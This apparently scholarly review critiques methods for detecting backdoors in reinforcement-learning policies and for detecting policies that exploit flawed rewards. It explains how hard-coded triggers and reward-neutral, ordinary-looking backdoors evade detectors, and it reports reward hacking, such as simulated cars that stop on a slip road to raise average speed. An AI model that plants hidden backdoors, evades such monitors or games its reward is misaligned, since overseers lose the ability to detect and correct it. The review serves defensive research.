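BehaviorGuard's AUC was above 0.90 in all four Atari games that Yu and colleagues tried (Breakout, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). They tested it against the TrojDRL attack. Kiourti and colleagues measured that attack's effect on performance by putting the patch on nearly every screen. If Yu and colleagues did the same, almost every step in the triggered runs was abnormal. A real attacker might show the patch for only the 20 or so screens needed to lose a life, which is 1% of a 2,000-step run. If each of those steps scored 111.25, they would still raise the run's mean BDS by about 1.1. If each scored 5, they would raise it by less than 0.04, which could easily be too small to distinguish from normal variation between runs.

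BehaviorGuard also tries to correct a policy while it is running. Once BDS has exceeded the 95th percentile of clean steps five times in a row, BehaviorGuard replaces the policy's action with probability 0.5 at each step. The replacement is the action that clean runs most often took at the same time step, whatever the current state of the game. Yu and colleagues report that this raised the average score in triggered Breakout from 33 to 518, above the 445 scored without a trigger or a defence. Their mitigation rate is 1 when a defence restores clean performance. Under reward-constrained attacks it was 1.090 for BehaviorGuard, compared with 0.641 for BIRD and 0.722 for SHINE, which repairs a policy in much the same way. Under ordinary attacks SHINE was slightly ahead, with 1.074 to BehaviorGuard's 1.054. Yu and colleagues attribute rates above 1 to regularisation, but it is hard to see how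 an agent could play better than normal with half its actions chosen by time step alone and the other half by a triggered policy. A recorded sequence of actions might work for a while if every game started identically and had no randomness, but that would not carry over to less predictable environments. The Atari scores are also the best of four threshold settings in each game. The settings made little difference, but a defender with no triggered episodes could not have chosen between them.

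BehaviorGuard is quick to set up. Yu and colleagues needed 18.8 minutes to record a baseline from 1,000 episodes and 16.2 minutes to run 1,000 more with detection and correction switched on, 35 minutes in total. BIRD took 1.32 hours and SHINE 6.75 hours, nearly all of it to repair the policy beforehand. A repaired policy then runs at its normal speed, about 13.7 minutes per 1,000 episodes, whereas BehaviorGuard adds about 2.5 minutes per 1,000 episodes for as long as the policy is in use. At these rates, BehaviorGuard's total time would exceed BIRD's after roughly 25,000 episodes.

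### Is there a trace without the trigger?

None of these results settles whether a poisoned policy can be detected before it encounters the trigger. Yu and colleagues give no AUC for distinguishing poisoned policies from clean ones when the trigger is absent. Their direct evidence is the pair of plots for Breakout and sumo, but they do not state whether the trigger was present when they recorded the scores. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a backdoored policy as "indistinguishable from a clean model on benign inputs", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it can be detected without the trigger.

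The test on the three competitive games cannot fill the gap, because it compared clean episodes with triggered ones. Yu and colleagues do not say which policy played the clean episodes, but even if it was a separate clean policy, the trigger alone could explain the difference in scores. A separate clean policy may have played the clean episodes in the Atari games, because the tables list the same Breakout score without a trigger, 445.3, for all three versions of TrojDRL. Three separately poisoned policies would be unlikely to get exactly the same score.

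Another problem with the sumo plot is that the wrestler's training could have made it steadier even without a backdoor. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) trained its victim, a recurrent network (one with a memory of earlier steps), to copy both a winning policy and a losing one. A network that copies by minimising its squared error learns the average of the moves it has seen in similar situations, and averages vary less than individual moves. Ruling this out would require training a second network to copy only the winning policy and comparing the two.

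Sumo may also be unrepresentative. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the poisoned wrestler won 28.1% of 1,000 matches without the trigger, compared with 35.5% of 1,000 for a normal agent. That gap is more than three standard errors, so the poisoned policy was measurably worse at its ordinary task. In the other three games they tried, the win rates of poisoned and normal agents were within about one percentage point of each other. If the trace in sumo comes from a policy that never learned to wrestle properly, poisoning may leave no similar trace in games where the poisoned policy plays as well as a clean one.

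Reese and colleagues provide better evidence that poisoning leaves traces even when the trigger is absent. They describe a detector from the TrojAI programme that examines agents in a grid world with lava, using only observations without a trigger. For each observation, it calculates how much the agent's outputs would change if each part of the input changed slightly. A neural network then classifies the agent from these sensitivities and from the entropy of its action probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. The detector had an AUC of 0.99, and 0.98 on a randomised version of the environment for which nobody had tuned it. In one example, lava in front of a clean agent made it less likely to step forward but had no such effect on a poisoned agent.

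So at least some poisoned policies differ a lot from clean ones on ordinary inputs. But this detector needs access to the network's internals to calculate the sensitivities, and it was trained on agents already known to be clean or poisoned. Reese and colleagues do not report how well the entropy works on its own. The trace they illustrate also depends on how the agent responds to a particular state, and BDS discards most of that information by comparing every step with the same means.

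### Whose runs supply the baseline?

A baseline recorded from the suspect policy itself cannot reveal a trigger-free trace. With such a baseline, BDS measures the probabilities in the suspect's untriggered play against their own mean and spread, so the average BDS is K/2 whatever those probabilities are. The tail statistic is similarly about 5% by construction.

A baseline from a different, clean policy preserves the trace, but also every difference between the two policies that is unrelated to poisoning. In the three-action example, a second clean policy trained in the same way might have average probabilities of 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with the same standard deviations. Its average BDS would then be 1.75 instead of 1.5. More runs would not help, because they would only make the tester more confident that the two policies differ.

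Such differences may well be common. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn to estimate the value of each action and then take the best one. In a typical Atari set-up, a handful of learning updates changed the preferred action in a large fraction of states. Two clean copies of one agent, saved moments apart, can therefore prefer different actions in many states. This does not translate directly into BDS, since a preferred action can change when two actions are almost equally good, and changes in different states may cancel out in the averages. But a tester still cannot treat one clean policy as the definition of clean behaviour. The baseline would have to include enough independently trained clean policies to show how much they vary, and a poisoned policy would have to fall outside that range. Yu and colleagues say that they evaluated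 multiple clean and backdoored policies for each task, but they do not report this comparison.

*TMT* (2026), a detector for robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions, avoids the problem by trying only to detect when a backdoor activates. It is calibrated only on trusted runs without a trigger and needs no uncompromised policy for comparison. A run counts as benign even if the robot fails at its task, so the detector can treat ordinary failures as normal. Unlike BehaviorGuard, however, it needs access to the policy's internal representations.

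Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on benign baselines and a simple way of correcting actions, and that both may need recalibration when conditions change, such as when the policy is updated. Schaul and colleagues saw preferences change quickly during training, so even a short update might require new clean runs, and the tester would again have to decide which policy to trust to produce them. Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately minimise drift to future work.

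Yu and colleagues also leave a continuous-action version of their drift constraint to future work, although they describe the competitive games as a continuous-action setting. The humanoid wrestlers have 17 joints. A policy for such a body normally outputs a range of likely movements for each joint, but the BDS formula needs a probability for each of K separate actions. They do not explain which numbers they used in place of these probabilities, so it is hard to tell what the wrestlers' scores measure.

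## What other behavioural signs give away a poisoned policy?

Most known attacks on policies are designed to make the agent fail, so a collapse in reward is an obvious sign of poisoning. Three defences from 2022 to 2024, PolicyCleanse, BIRD and SHINE, rely on this sign. PolicyGuard, from 2026, detects unfamiliar behaviour instead, so in principle it can catch a backdoor that doesn't reduce the agent's reward.

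### Searching for moves that make an agent fail

In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) test agents in competitive games, where an opponent's moves may be the trigger. They freeze the suspect agent and train a new opponent against it. In each practice game, the opponent acts for 10 steps against a humanoid, or 40 against a four-legged ant, and receives the negative of the suspect's reward. The opponent then stays idle for 50 steps while they add up the suspect's reward. If the total is abnormally low, the opponent gets a bonus of 1,000; otherwise it loses 1,000. Over many games, the opponent becomes more likely to make the moves that earn the bonus.

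The idle phase is necessary because a triggered agent takes time to fail. Guo and colleagues found that its total reward fell clearly below normal only after about 40 steps. The idle phase probably also helps avoid false alarms, because it gives a clean agent time to recover from a bad start.

To decide what counts as abnormally low for an ant, the tester runs the suspect 500 times against an idle opponent and reverses the sign of each total, so that higher numbers are worse. The threshold is

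T = m + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD

where m is the median of the 500 numbers and MAD is their median distance from m. If the numbers follow a bell curve, 1.4826 × MAD is their standard deviation, so a result has to be about four standard deviations worse than usual. For humanoids, a fall is enough.

Guo and colleagues tried this on 50 poisoned and 50 clean agents for each type of agent and game, and classified all of them correctly. But individual searches often failed. Each search uses one random seed, which fixes the starting conditions, and at least 11.6% of seeds led to a trigger for ants and at least 36.6% for humanoids. At those rates, if seeds were independent, a 95% chance of at least one success would require 25 seeds for an ant and 7 for a humanoid. Guo and colleagues also report that three seeds were enough to expose every backdoor. Three seeds at 11.6% would succeed only 31% of the time,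 so most of the agents in that experiment must have been much easier to trigger.

The search works less well when the planted failure is mild. Guo and colleagues also built agents whose trigger made them stand still or move at random. These agents failed less often once triggered (at most 39.4% of the time for ants and 75.9% for humanoids), and the search found their triggers less often. If a backdoor left the reward unchanged, the opponent would never receive its bonus, so training would have nothing to reinforce.

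In sumo, by contrast, the poisoned wrestlers were so fragile that almost any unusual move could make them fall, including those of an untrained opponent. Guo and colleagues suspect that the wrestlers had overfitted to normal opponents. This is another reason to doubt that signs of poisoning in sumo will carry over to other games.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *BIRD* (2023), exploit a side effect of tampering with rewards. If the attacker pays the policy to obey a trigger, the value network learns to forecast high rewards whenever the trigger appears. BIRD searches for a small, compact change to the agent's observations that raises this forecast as far as possible. It then adds the change to every observation in a clean environment and measures what happens to the real reward:

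φ = (average reward with the change − average reward without it) / largest possible difference in reward

BIRD classifies the policy as poisoned if φ is −0.9 or lower. In a clean agent, poisoning has not distorted the value network's forecasts, so a change that raises the forecast should either help the agent or make little difference.

The threshold suits games in which a triggered agent loses nearly all its score. With the real patch on every screen, the average score of the poisoned Q\*bert policies fell by 99%, from 13,488 to 150. In You Shall Not Pass, where the trigger is a sequence of the opponent's moves, the poisoned agents won 52.8% of games without the trigger and 16.5% with it. φ calculated from those win rates would be only −0.36, even for the true trigger. Chen and colleagues say that the threshold needs adjusting for policies that are not close to optimal.

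Chen and colleagues tested ten policies in each setting, five of them poisoned, and report F1 scores. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of poisoned policies flagged, FP the number of clean ones flagged, and FN the number of poisoned ones missed. BIRD scored 1.000 against one of the attacks on cooperating teams. Its 0.909 in Q\*bert means that it caught all five poisoned policies and wrongly flagged one clean one. In You Shall Not Pass it scored 0.667, which is what a detector would get by flagging all ten.

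The poor result against opponent triggers may have causes besides the threshold. BIRD changes individual observations, while the real trigger unfolds over several steps and the poisoned agent has a memory. BACKDOORL also trains its victims to copy demonstrations, so there may be no tampered reward to inflate a value network's estimates. And an attacker who knows about BIRD could supply a clean value network alongside the poisoned policy, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

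Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, start from games the agent has lost. They fit a model that predicts a game's final reward from its steps and gives each step a weight. In lost games, the steps with the highest weights are most likely to contain the trigger. SHINE then hides as much of the observation at those steps as it can without changing the agent's action. The part it cannot hide is the suspected trigger, and SHINE retrains the agent to ignore it.

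SHINE recovered the trigger patches in three Atari games almost perfectly, with F1 scores of 0.997 or 0.998 against the real patches. It scored 0.930 to 0.981 in three games where the trigger was an opponent's behaviour, but that behaviour was just standing still for a few steps. SHINE averages the suspicious observations over many lost games, which would blur a trigger that varied. It also assumes that a patch always has the same shape and position.

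Unlike PolicyCleanse and BIRD, SHINE does not need a clean environment. It does need runs in which the backdoor made the agent fail, although Yuan and colleagues found that 20 were enough. If the backdoor never reduces the reward, there are no failed runs to explain. SHINE also does not determine whether an agent is poisoned. Yuan and colleagues recommend applying it to any agent, because retraining did little or no harm to clean ones.

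### PolicyGuard and unfamiliar behaviour

PolicyGuard, which Guo and Huang presented at the ICML conference in 2026, uses the same kind of model as SHINE to predict a game's final reward. However, it uses only the model's uncertainty about the predictions, not the predictions themselves.

The model is a Gaussian process, which predicts an unknown quantity at a new point from its values at known points. Each prediction comes with a posterior variance, which measures the uncertainty that remains after taking the known points into account. PolicyGuard's model measures the similarity of two points, h and h′, with the function

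k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2γ²)

where ‖h − h′‖ is the distance between them and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the simplest case, with one known point and no noise, the variance at a new point is 1 − k². It is 0 at the known point, 0.22 at a distance of γ/2, 0.63 at γ and 0.98 at 2γ. The variance therefore measures how unfamiliar the new point is. Whether the reward was high or low has no effect on it in this example.

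To set up PolicyGuard, the tester records 20,000 episodes of normal play, each with at most 200 steps. A neural network encodes every state and action, together with the history of the episode so far, as a list of numbers. A Gaussian process then compares these lists. There may be up to four million of them, so the model summarises them with a much smaller set of "inducing points" (Guo and Huang give the number as 600 in one place and 100 in another). One part of the model compares individual steps, and another compares whole episodes.

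PolicyGuard compares whole episodes, but a detector that has to raise an alarm during an episode has only the steps so far. PolicyGuard therefore builds pseudo-trajectories, which join those steps to the endings of recorded normal episodes. If a live game has reached step 50, for example, it adds steps 51 to 200 from a recorded episode and calculates the variance at step 50, then repeats this with other recorded endings. The encoding of step 50 depends only on the steps up to that point, so the borrowed endings affect only the part of the model that compares whole episodes. In Guo and Huang's tests, accuracy fell with fewer than 64 pseudo-trajectories.

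An unusual ending could give a misleadingly high variance, so PolicyGuard combines the variances with an interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the values and averages the rest. If eight endings gave variances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.41, the ordinary mean would be 0.085, but the interquartile mean would be 0.04.

### Does the theory show that PolicyGuard works?

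Guo and Huang give a theorem about detection and a bound on the variance, which implies that a new step has low variance if enough steps from normal play lie close to it. As the tester records more play, any normal step has more neighbours within an ever smaller distance, and its variance approaches zero.

This is a reason to expect few false alarms after enough recording, but it does not show that triggered steps have a high variance. The proof also assumes a Gaussian process that uses all the recorded data, whereas PolicyGuard relies on a few hundred inducing points. Recording more episodes can only improve how closely those points cover normal play up to a limit, so the variance may stay well above zero for some normal steps.

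The detection theorem states that triggered steps have a higher expected score than normal ones, but its proof assumes that a triggered step lies further from the nearest inducing point than a normal step does. The variance roughly measures distance from the inducing points, so the proof assumes most of its conclusion.

Even the remaining inference, that greater distance means higher variance, can fail. Suppose two inducing points are 0.46γ apart and the model's values at both are certain. A new point off to one side, 0.67γ from each, has a variance of 0.33. A new point in line with them, 0.69γ from one and 1.15γ from the other, is further from both but has a variance of only 0.18. The case for PolicyGuard therefore depends on its experiments.

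### Results on seven games

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on 10,000 state-action pairs from three Atari games with patch triggers and four competitive games with opponent triggers. They took triggered pairs only from the first four steps after the trigger. The agents failed only after at least 7 consecutive bad steps in the Atari games and 10 in the competitive ones, so an alarm within four steps would leave time to intervene.

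They repeated the tests with hard-coded backdoors, in which an if-statement switches control to a separate malicious policy. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Method | Patch trigger, learned | Patch trigger, hard-coded | Opponent trigger, learned | Opponent trigger, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 | – | – |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | 0.476 | – | – |
| Neural Cleanse (black-box version for hard-coded triggers) | 0.714 | 0.500 | – | – |
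| PolicyCleanse | – | – | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.878 |

STRIP, a method from image classification, did better than PolicyGuard against learned patch triggers, but unlike PolicyGuard it needs the policy's action probabilities. The 0.718 for PolicyCleanse is consistent with its perfect record in the earlier tests, because those tests required it to classify whole agents rather than individual steps.

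PolicyGuard's weakest result was 0.766, for ants racing in Run to Goal, slightly below SHINE's 0.781. In a separate experiment on triggers of 5 to 20 steps, Guo and Huang report an AUROC above 0.85 at every length for the same game, but they don't explain the difference.

Against Q-Inception, a version of the adversarial inception attack, PolicyGuard did nearly as well in Pong as in Breakout. In Pong its AUROC was 0.843, and it caught 75.3% of triggered steps with a false positive rate of about 10%. It can miss some triggered steps and still catch the attack, because it has several chances before the agent fails. If errors were independent, it would miss all of the first four triggered steps less than 1% of the time.

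It is less clear that PolicyGuard detects bad behaviour in these tests. The states it examines include the trigger, which in the Atari games was a patch of random pixels that never appears in normal play. The patch alone could make a step unfamiliar, even if the agent's action was sensible. Showing the same patch to a clean policy would help to show whether the patch or the agent's behaviour causes the alarms. If PolicyGuard raised just as many alarms for the clean policy, it would be detecting strange observations, which is still useful at run time but gives no evidence that a policy contains a backdoor.

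Accuracy in practice may also differ from these results because of the policies used in the test. Guo and Huang took the normal steps from clean policies and the triggered steps from poisoned ones, and fitted the Gaussian process to data from other policies. A user would instead compare triggered and untriggered steps of a single policy, with a baseline from that same policy. Accuracy could be higher in that setting because the baseline would match the policy's own normal play, or lower if some of the measured difference came from the clean and poisoned policies playing differently even without a trigger.

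### Why hard-coding defeats some tests

The methods that fell to about 0.5 all depend on how a trained network responds to inputs that resemble or contain the trigger. A learned backdoor usually responds to more than the exact trigger. The moves PolicyCleanse found often looked different from the real trigger moves but still made the agent fail. A search can therefore improve a rough guess in small steps. An if-statement can require an exact match, in which case a near miss has no effect and leaves the search nothing to improve. Even for a patch of nine grey pixels with 256 possible shades each, there are about 5 × 10²¹ possibilities, far too many for random guessing.

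STRIP and SCALE-UP alter an input that may already contain the trigger, rather than searching for one, and check whether the network's output stays the same. STRIP blends the input with other images, and SCALE-UP multiplies its pixel values. A learned trigger often still works after such changes. But if the if-statement no longer matches the altered patch, the normal policy takes over and responds like any clean policy.

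SHINE and PolicyGuard work from what happened when the real trigger appeared. In both kinds of attack, the agent sees the trigger and then acts badly, whether the bad actions come from the same network or a separate one. Their scores were even slightly higher for hard-coded backdoors.

### Signs inside the network

A poisoned policy's behaviour can look normal even when the network's internal calculations do not. Vyas and colleagues first tested a defence that filters out any part of an observation that does not fit the patterns of clean play. It removed a white square from the Breakout screen but not their missing-brick trigger, because the altered wall still looked like part of the game. PolicyGuard's Atari tests used only random patches, so they do not show how it would handle such a trigger.

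In their lava grid world, Vyas and colleagues compared the activations of 256 neurons when the agent could see the trigger and when it could see the goal. Some neurons responded very differently, although the attacker had rewarded the agent similarly for reaching either one. This led to the detector described earlier. In its best version, each neuron's normal range ran from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of its activations during clean play. By definition, about 4% of normal activations fall outside that range, or two to three of the 64 neurons at each step, so an alarm requires more than a few outliers.

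The true and false positive rates given earlier are for the best of 720 combinations of nine ranges and 80 alarm thresholds. A user without triggered episodes could not have picked that combination. The paper gives its highest AUC as 0.96 in the introduction and 0.98 in the results. Both figures are higher than PolicyGuard's, but the paper's detector judges a whole episode, which is easier than judging a single step.

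The TrojAI detector from the previous section, which classifies policies by how sensitive their outputs are to small changes in ordinary states, also looks inside the network. *Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents this approach as a way to examine how a policy evaluates states before it chooses an action. Reese and colleagues explain that the outputs include the network's reward forecast as well as its action scores.

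Acharya and colleagues report that the approach also works for new environments and modified network architectures. However, its need for labelled examples makes it hard to use in practice. The TrojAI challenge provided 300 policies for training and testing, which Vyas and colleagues consider more than ordinary users in areas such as autonomous driving could obtain.

Hard-coding would probably defeat this approach too, because a small change to an ordinary state would affect only the normal policy's outputs. A detector of unusual activations might also fail if it monitored only the normal policy's network, which has never learned to respond to the trigger.

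### What each sign needs and misses

An attacker can make a backdoor difficult for most of these tests to detect without hard-coding anything. The trigger could be an ordinary-looking scene, and the planted behaviour could be an action that the policy often takes in similar states and that does not reduce its reward. For example, a delivery robot might take a slightly different but equally fast route past a particular building. PolicyCleanse, BIRD and SHINE rely on a loss of reward, and here there would be none. PolicyGuard might not detect anything unusual in the scene or the action. Tests that examine the network's internals might still detect the backdoor, but Vyas and colleagues and Acharya and colleagues tested them on agents whose backdoors made them walk into lava.

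| Sign | Method | What the tester needs | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure after certain opponent moves | PolicyCleanse | Control of the opponent and many trial games | Mild failures; triggers that require an exact match |
| High forecast of reward but low real reward | BIRD | The value network that the attacker's rewards misled | Opponent triggers; agents that often lose anyway |
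| A common cause of lost games | SHINE | About 20 failed runs | Backdoors that do not reduce reward; triggers that move or vary |
| Unfamiliar states and actions | PolicyGuard | 20,000 clean episodes, and the trigger to appear | Ordinary-looking triggers followed by ordinary actions |
| Unusual neuron activations | Vyas and colleagues | Access to the network, clean episodes, and the trigger to appear | Triggers that keep activations within their normal range |
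| Unusual sensitivity to ordinary states | Acharya and colleagues | Access to the network and many policies known to be clean or poisoned | Hard-coded backdoors |

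## Can the same tests find a policy that is faulty but not sabotaged?

A policy can fail badly without any attacker. Its designer may reward the wrong thing, choose a network that is too small for the task, or stop training too early. The policy may also encounter a situation that it never learned to handle, such as an awkward parking space.

A fault caused by a flawed reward often shows on ordinary inputs, since nobody has tried to hide it, and in that respect it should be easier to find than a backdoor. But PolicyCleanse, BIRD and SHINE rely on a loss of reward and would probably miss it, because a policy that exploits a flawed reward collects more of that reward than a sound policy does.

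### How a flawed reward produces a faulty policy

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on a proxy reward and then measured how well the policies did on the true reward. In one simulation, a policy controls cars that join a motorway from a slip road. The true aim is to keep journey times short, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road.

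Stopping instead of merging can increase the proxy reward, which is based on average speed. For example, suppose that merging would slow all 20 cars from 15 to 14 metres per second. If one car stops instead and the other 19 keep going at 15, the average speed is 14.25. The proxy reward is therefore higher than if the car had merged, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination.

Pan and colleagues tried nine proxy rewards in four environments: traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with a different quantity, and one measured speed only near a motorway merge. Five of the nine led to policies with a low true reward. In four of those five, the behaviour changed suddenly as the network grew, so the change was hard to predict from smaller networks. Checking that the proxy correlates with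 the true reward would not have helped much either, because the correlation was positive in every case they report except the motorway merge with average speed as the proxy.

Whether a policy counts as faulty also depends on whose aims define the true reward. In the insulin simulation, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the patient's medical risk, but the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues took cost as the true reward and so counted this policy as faulty, but a patient with good insurance might prefer it.

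### Fault or unfamiliar conditions?

A sound policy can look as anomalous as a faulty one when conditions change. Suppose a driving policy's clean baseline was recorded on dry roads. On ice, a sound policy might brake earlier and more gently than it did in the baseline, and BehaviorGuard could raise an alarm. It could raise the same alarm if a faulty policy braked for no reason on a dry road. A sound policy might also slide off the icy road because nobody trained it for ice. That would limit where people should use the policy, but it would not mean the policy had learned the wrong thing.

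To tell these cases apart, the tester can change the conditions and the policy separately. If the suspect policy still brakes for no reason on a dry road, ice is not the cause. If a trusted policy also behaves oddly on ice, the conditions are probably the cause. This comparison is weaker when neither policy has experience of ice, because two sound policies may then go wrong in different ways. The baseline cannot come from the suspect policy, because a car that always stops on the slip road looks normal compared with its own past behaviour.

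A failure is also easier to attribute if the tester knows that the task was possible. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) tested an agent that parks a car among 20 spaces. They varied the car's starting position and heading, the target space and the positions of the parked cars, within rules that keep the task solvable, such as requiring the target space to be empty. The same rules applied in training, so a crash in one of these tests points to a weakness in the agent.

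### Polynomaly

Pan and colleagues turned their traffic and COVID policies into a benchmark, Polynomaly, for detecting faulty policies without access to the true reward. They trained networks of various sizes and averaged each policy's true reward over 5 to 32 runs. One of the researchers then labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous relative to the others. They left out the ambiguous policies, so the benchmark is easier than real use.

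The detector compares each policy with a trusted one, which people have checked and found acceptable but not outstanding. Pan and colleagues chose small or medium-sized networks as trusted policies because these did reasonably well without exploiting the proxy.

During a test, the suspect policy acts and the trusted policy only gives its opinion. At each step of a COVID run, or every tenth step of a traffic run, the detector takes the state that the suspect has reached and works out both policies' action distributions there. It then calculates the distance between the two distributions, P and Q. One measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

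JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P‖M) = Σ P log(P/M)

The other is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define as

H(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P − √Q)²

For continuous actions, such as a car's acceleration, an integral replaces the sum. In the COVID simulation, the policy can tighten, relax or maintain social distancing rules. Suppose that one day the trusted policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the suspect gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.31, out of a maximum of 0.69, and the Hellinger distance is 0.33, out of a maximum of 1.

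Both policies respond to the same state, so an action that is common overall but wrong for that state can produce a large distance, but BehaviorGuard would miss it.

The detector has to combine the distances from a whole run into one score. Pan and colleagues tried the mean and the range, which is the largest distance minus the smallest. The table gives the AUROC for each task.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
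|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge: wrong weights | 10 (7) | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Motorway merge: speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Motorway merge: speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Road bottleneck: wrong weights | 12 (9) | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| COVID: political cost ignored | 13 (6) | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Each detector scored below 0.6 on at least one task. The COVID results differ most, perhaps because of how the policies behave. The larger networks tightened the rules before infections had visibly risen, which is politically damaging, so they may have disagreed with the trusted policy strongly but on only a few days. Suppose a faulty policy matches the trusted one on 190 of 200 days and has a Hellinger distance of 0.33 on the other ten. Its mean distance is about 0.017 and its range is 0.33, whereas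 an acceptable policy that differs by 0.03 every day has a higher mean but a range of zero. Ranking by the mean would therefore make the acceptable policy look more suspicious, while ranking by the range, which depends on the tail, would order the two correctly.

The mean was almost useless when speed replaced journey time, even though stopping on a slip road is an obvious fault. The trusted policy for this task had a single hidden layer of four units, and such a crude policy may differ from sound policies about as much as from faulty ones. More generally, the distance measures disagreement with a mediocre policy, so a policy that drives much better than the trusted one will also look anomalous.

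There are too few policies to support firm conclusions about which detector is best. The first row of the table compares 7 problematic policies with 3 acceptable ones, which gives only 21 pairs, and each acceptable policy appears in a third of them. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F1 score at any threshold. For the first task it was 0.824 for all three detectors, but flagging all ten policies as problematic would give the same score, 2 × 7 / (2 × 7 + 3) = 0.824.

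More recent work uses far more data but classifies single episodes. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), Shihab, Akter and Sharma combined six detectors and tested them on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes. The detectors caught 81.7% of the episodes in which an agent exploited its reward, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were real cases. These figures need some caution because the paper elsewhere describes 2,156 labelled episodes as free of such behaviour, which leaves the number of real cases unclear.

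Two of the six detectors compare the proxy with the true objective, which Polynomaly assumes nobody can measure in use. Another needs only the agent's actions. It learns from normal episodes how likely each action is after the previous two, then calculates the perplexity of a new episode:

perplexity = 2^(−average of log₂ P(action | previous two actions))

A perplexity of 4 means that the actions were as hard to predict as a random choice among four equally likely actions. The detector flags an episode whose perplexity is more than two standard deviations above the normal average. Like BehaviorGuard's main score, this test misses unusually regular behaviour. For example, an agent that circles endlessly to collect the same small reward may repeat familiar moves and so have a low perplexity.

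### Searching for rare failures

Some policies do well nearly all the time and fail only from certain starting points. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. A typical humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. By the 3/p rule, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the 300,000 episodes used for training.

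Uesato and colleagues sped up the search by using data from weaker agents. An agent fails frequently early in training, often for reasons related to its later failures. They trained a network on these early failures to predict how likely the agent is to fail from a given starting point. To test the finished agent, they drew many starting points at random, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

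For the typical humanoid, this took 33 episodes on average instead of 110,000. The median improvement was a factor of 3,100 across five humanoids and 198 for simulated racing cars. The saving in time was smaller because the predictor took 70 minutes to train, but the total time still fell from an expected 77 hours to about an hour and a quarter.

Finding one failure doesn't show how common failures are. Since the search oversamples dangerous starting points, its raw failure rate is much too high. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each result by the natural probability of its starting point divided by the tester's probability of choosing it. Suppose 1% of race tracks are hard, and an agent crashes on 1% of hard tracks and never on easy ones. Its true crash rate is 1 in 10,000. If the tester makes half of 1,000 test tracks hard, the agent will crash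 about five times. Each hard track gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 5 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Testing on 1,000 tracks with the natural share of hard ones would probably have produced no crashes.

In the humanoid test, importance sampling needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. Importance sampling depends on the finished agent failing much as its earlier versions did. If the agent has a new weakness, the predictor may direct testing away from it.

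Biagiola and Tonella also learn from failures in training, but they construct difficult tests instead of picking them from a random sample. Their tool, Indago, trains a classifier to predict whether the agent will fail in a given configuration, then changes the configuration step by step to raise the predicted risk. In the parking task, for instance, it might turn the car to face away from its target. One version calculates which detail affects the prediction most and changes that one. Indago runs the agent only in the configuration with the highest predicted risk, which saves a lot of simulation.

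Biagiola and Tonella compared Indago with Uesato and colleagues' sampling method on parking, humanoid walking and self-driving. Indago found 50% more failures, and they were 78% more diverse by a measure based on clustering. Diversity matters because twenty crashes on the same bend may reveal only one weakness.

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) introduces STARLA, a method that searches for whole episodes that end in failure. It looks for functional faults, where the agent does something unsafe, as distinct from reward faults, where the agent scores too little. A test based on reward alone could miss the danger of a car that ignores stop signs, because the car may arrive early and earn a high reward.

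STARLA is a genetic algorithm that starts with recorded episodes and splices pairs of them together at points where the agent's value estimates for its actions are nearly the same in both. It also makes small changes to some states and lets the agent continue from there. It keeps the episodes that do best on any of three criteria: a low total reward, a high probability of a fault according to a classifier, or a small average gap between the probabilities of the agent's two most likely actions. A small gap suggests that the agent was unsure, so a slight change might cause a mistake.

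Zolfagharian and colleagues tried STARLA on two simple control tasks. In Cart-Pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, it found an average of 2,367 faulty episodes, compared with 1,789 for random testing with the same number of runs. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to climb a hill, the figures were 466 and 390. But these failures were not rare. Random testing found a fault in about a third of its 5,441 Cart-Pole episodes. The humanoids that Uesato and colleagues tested failed thousands of times less often, and it is unknown whether STARLA would beat random testing on them.

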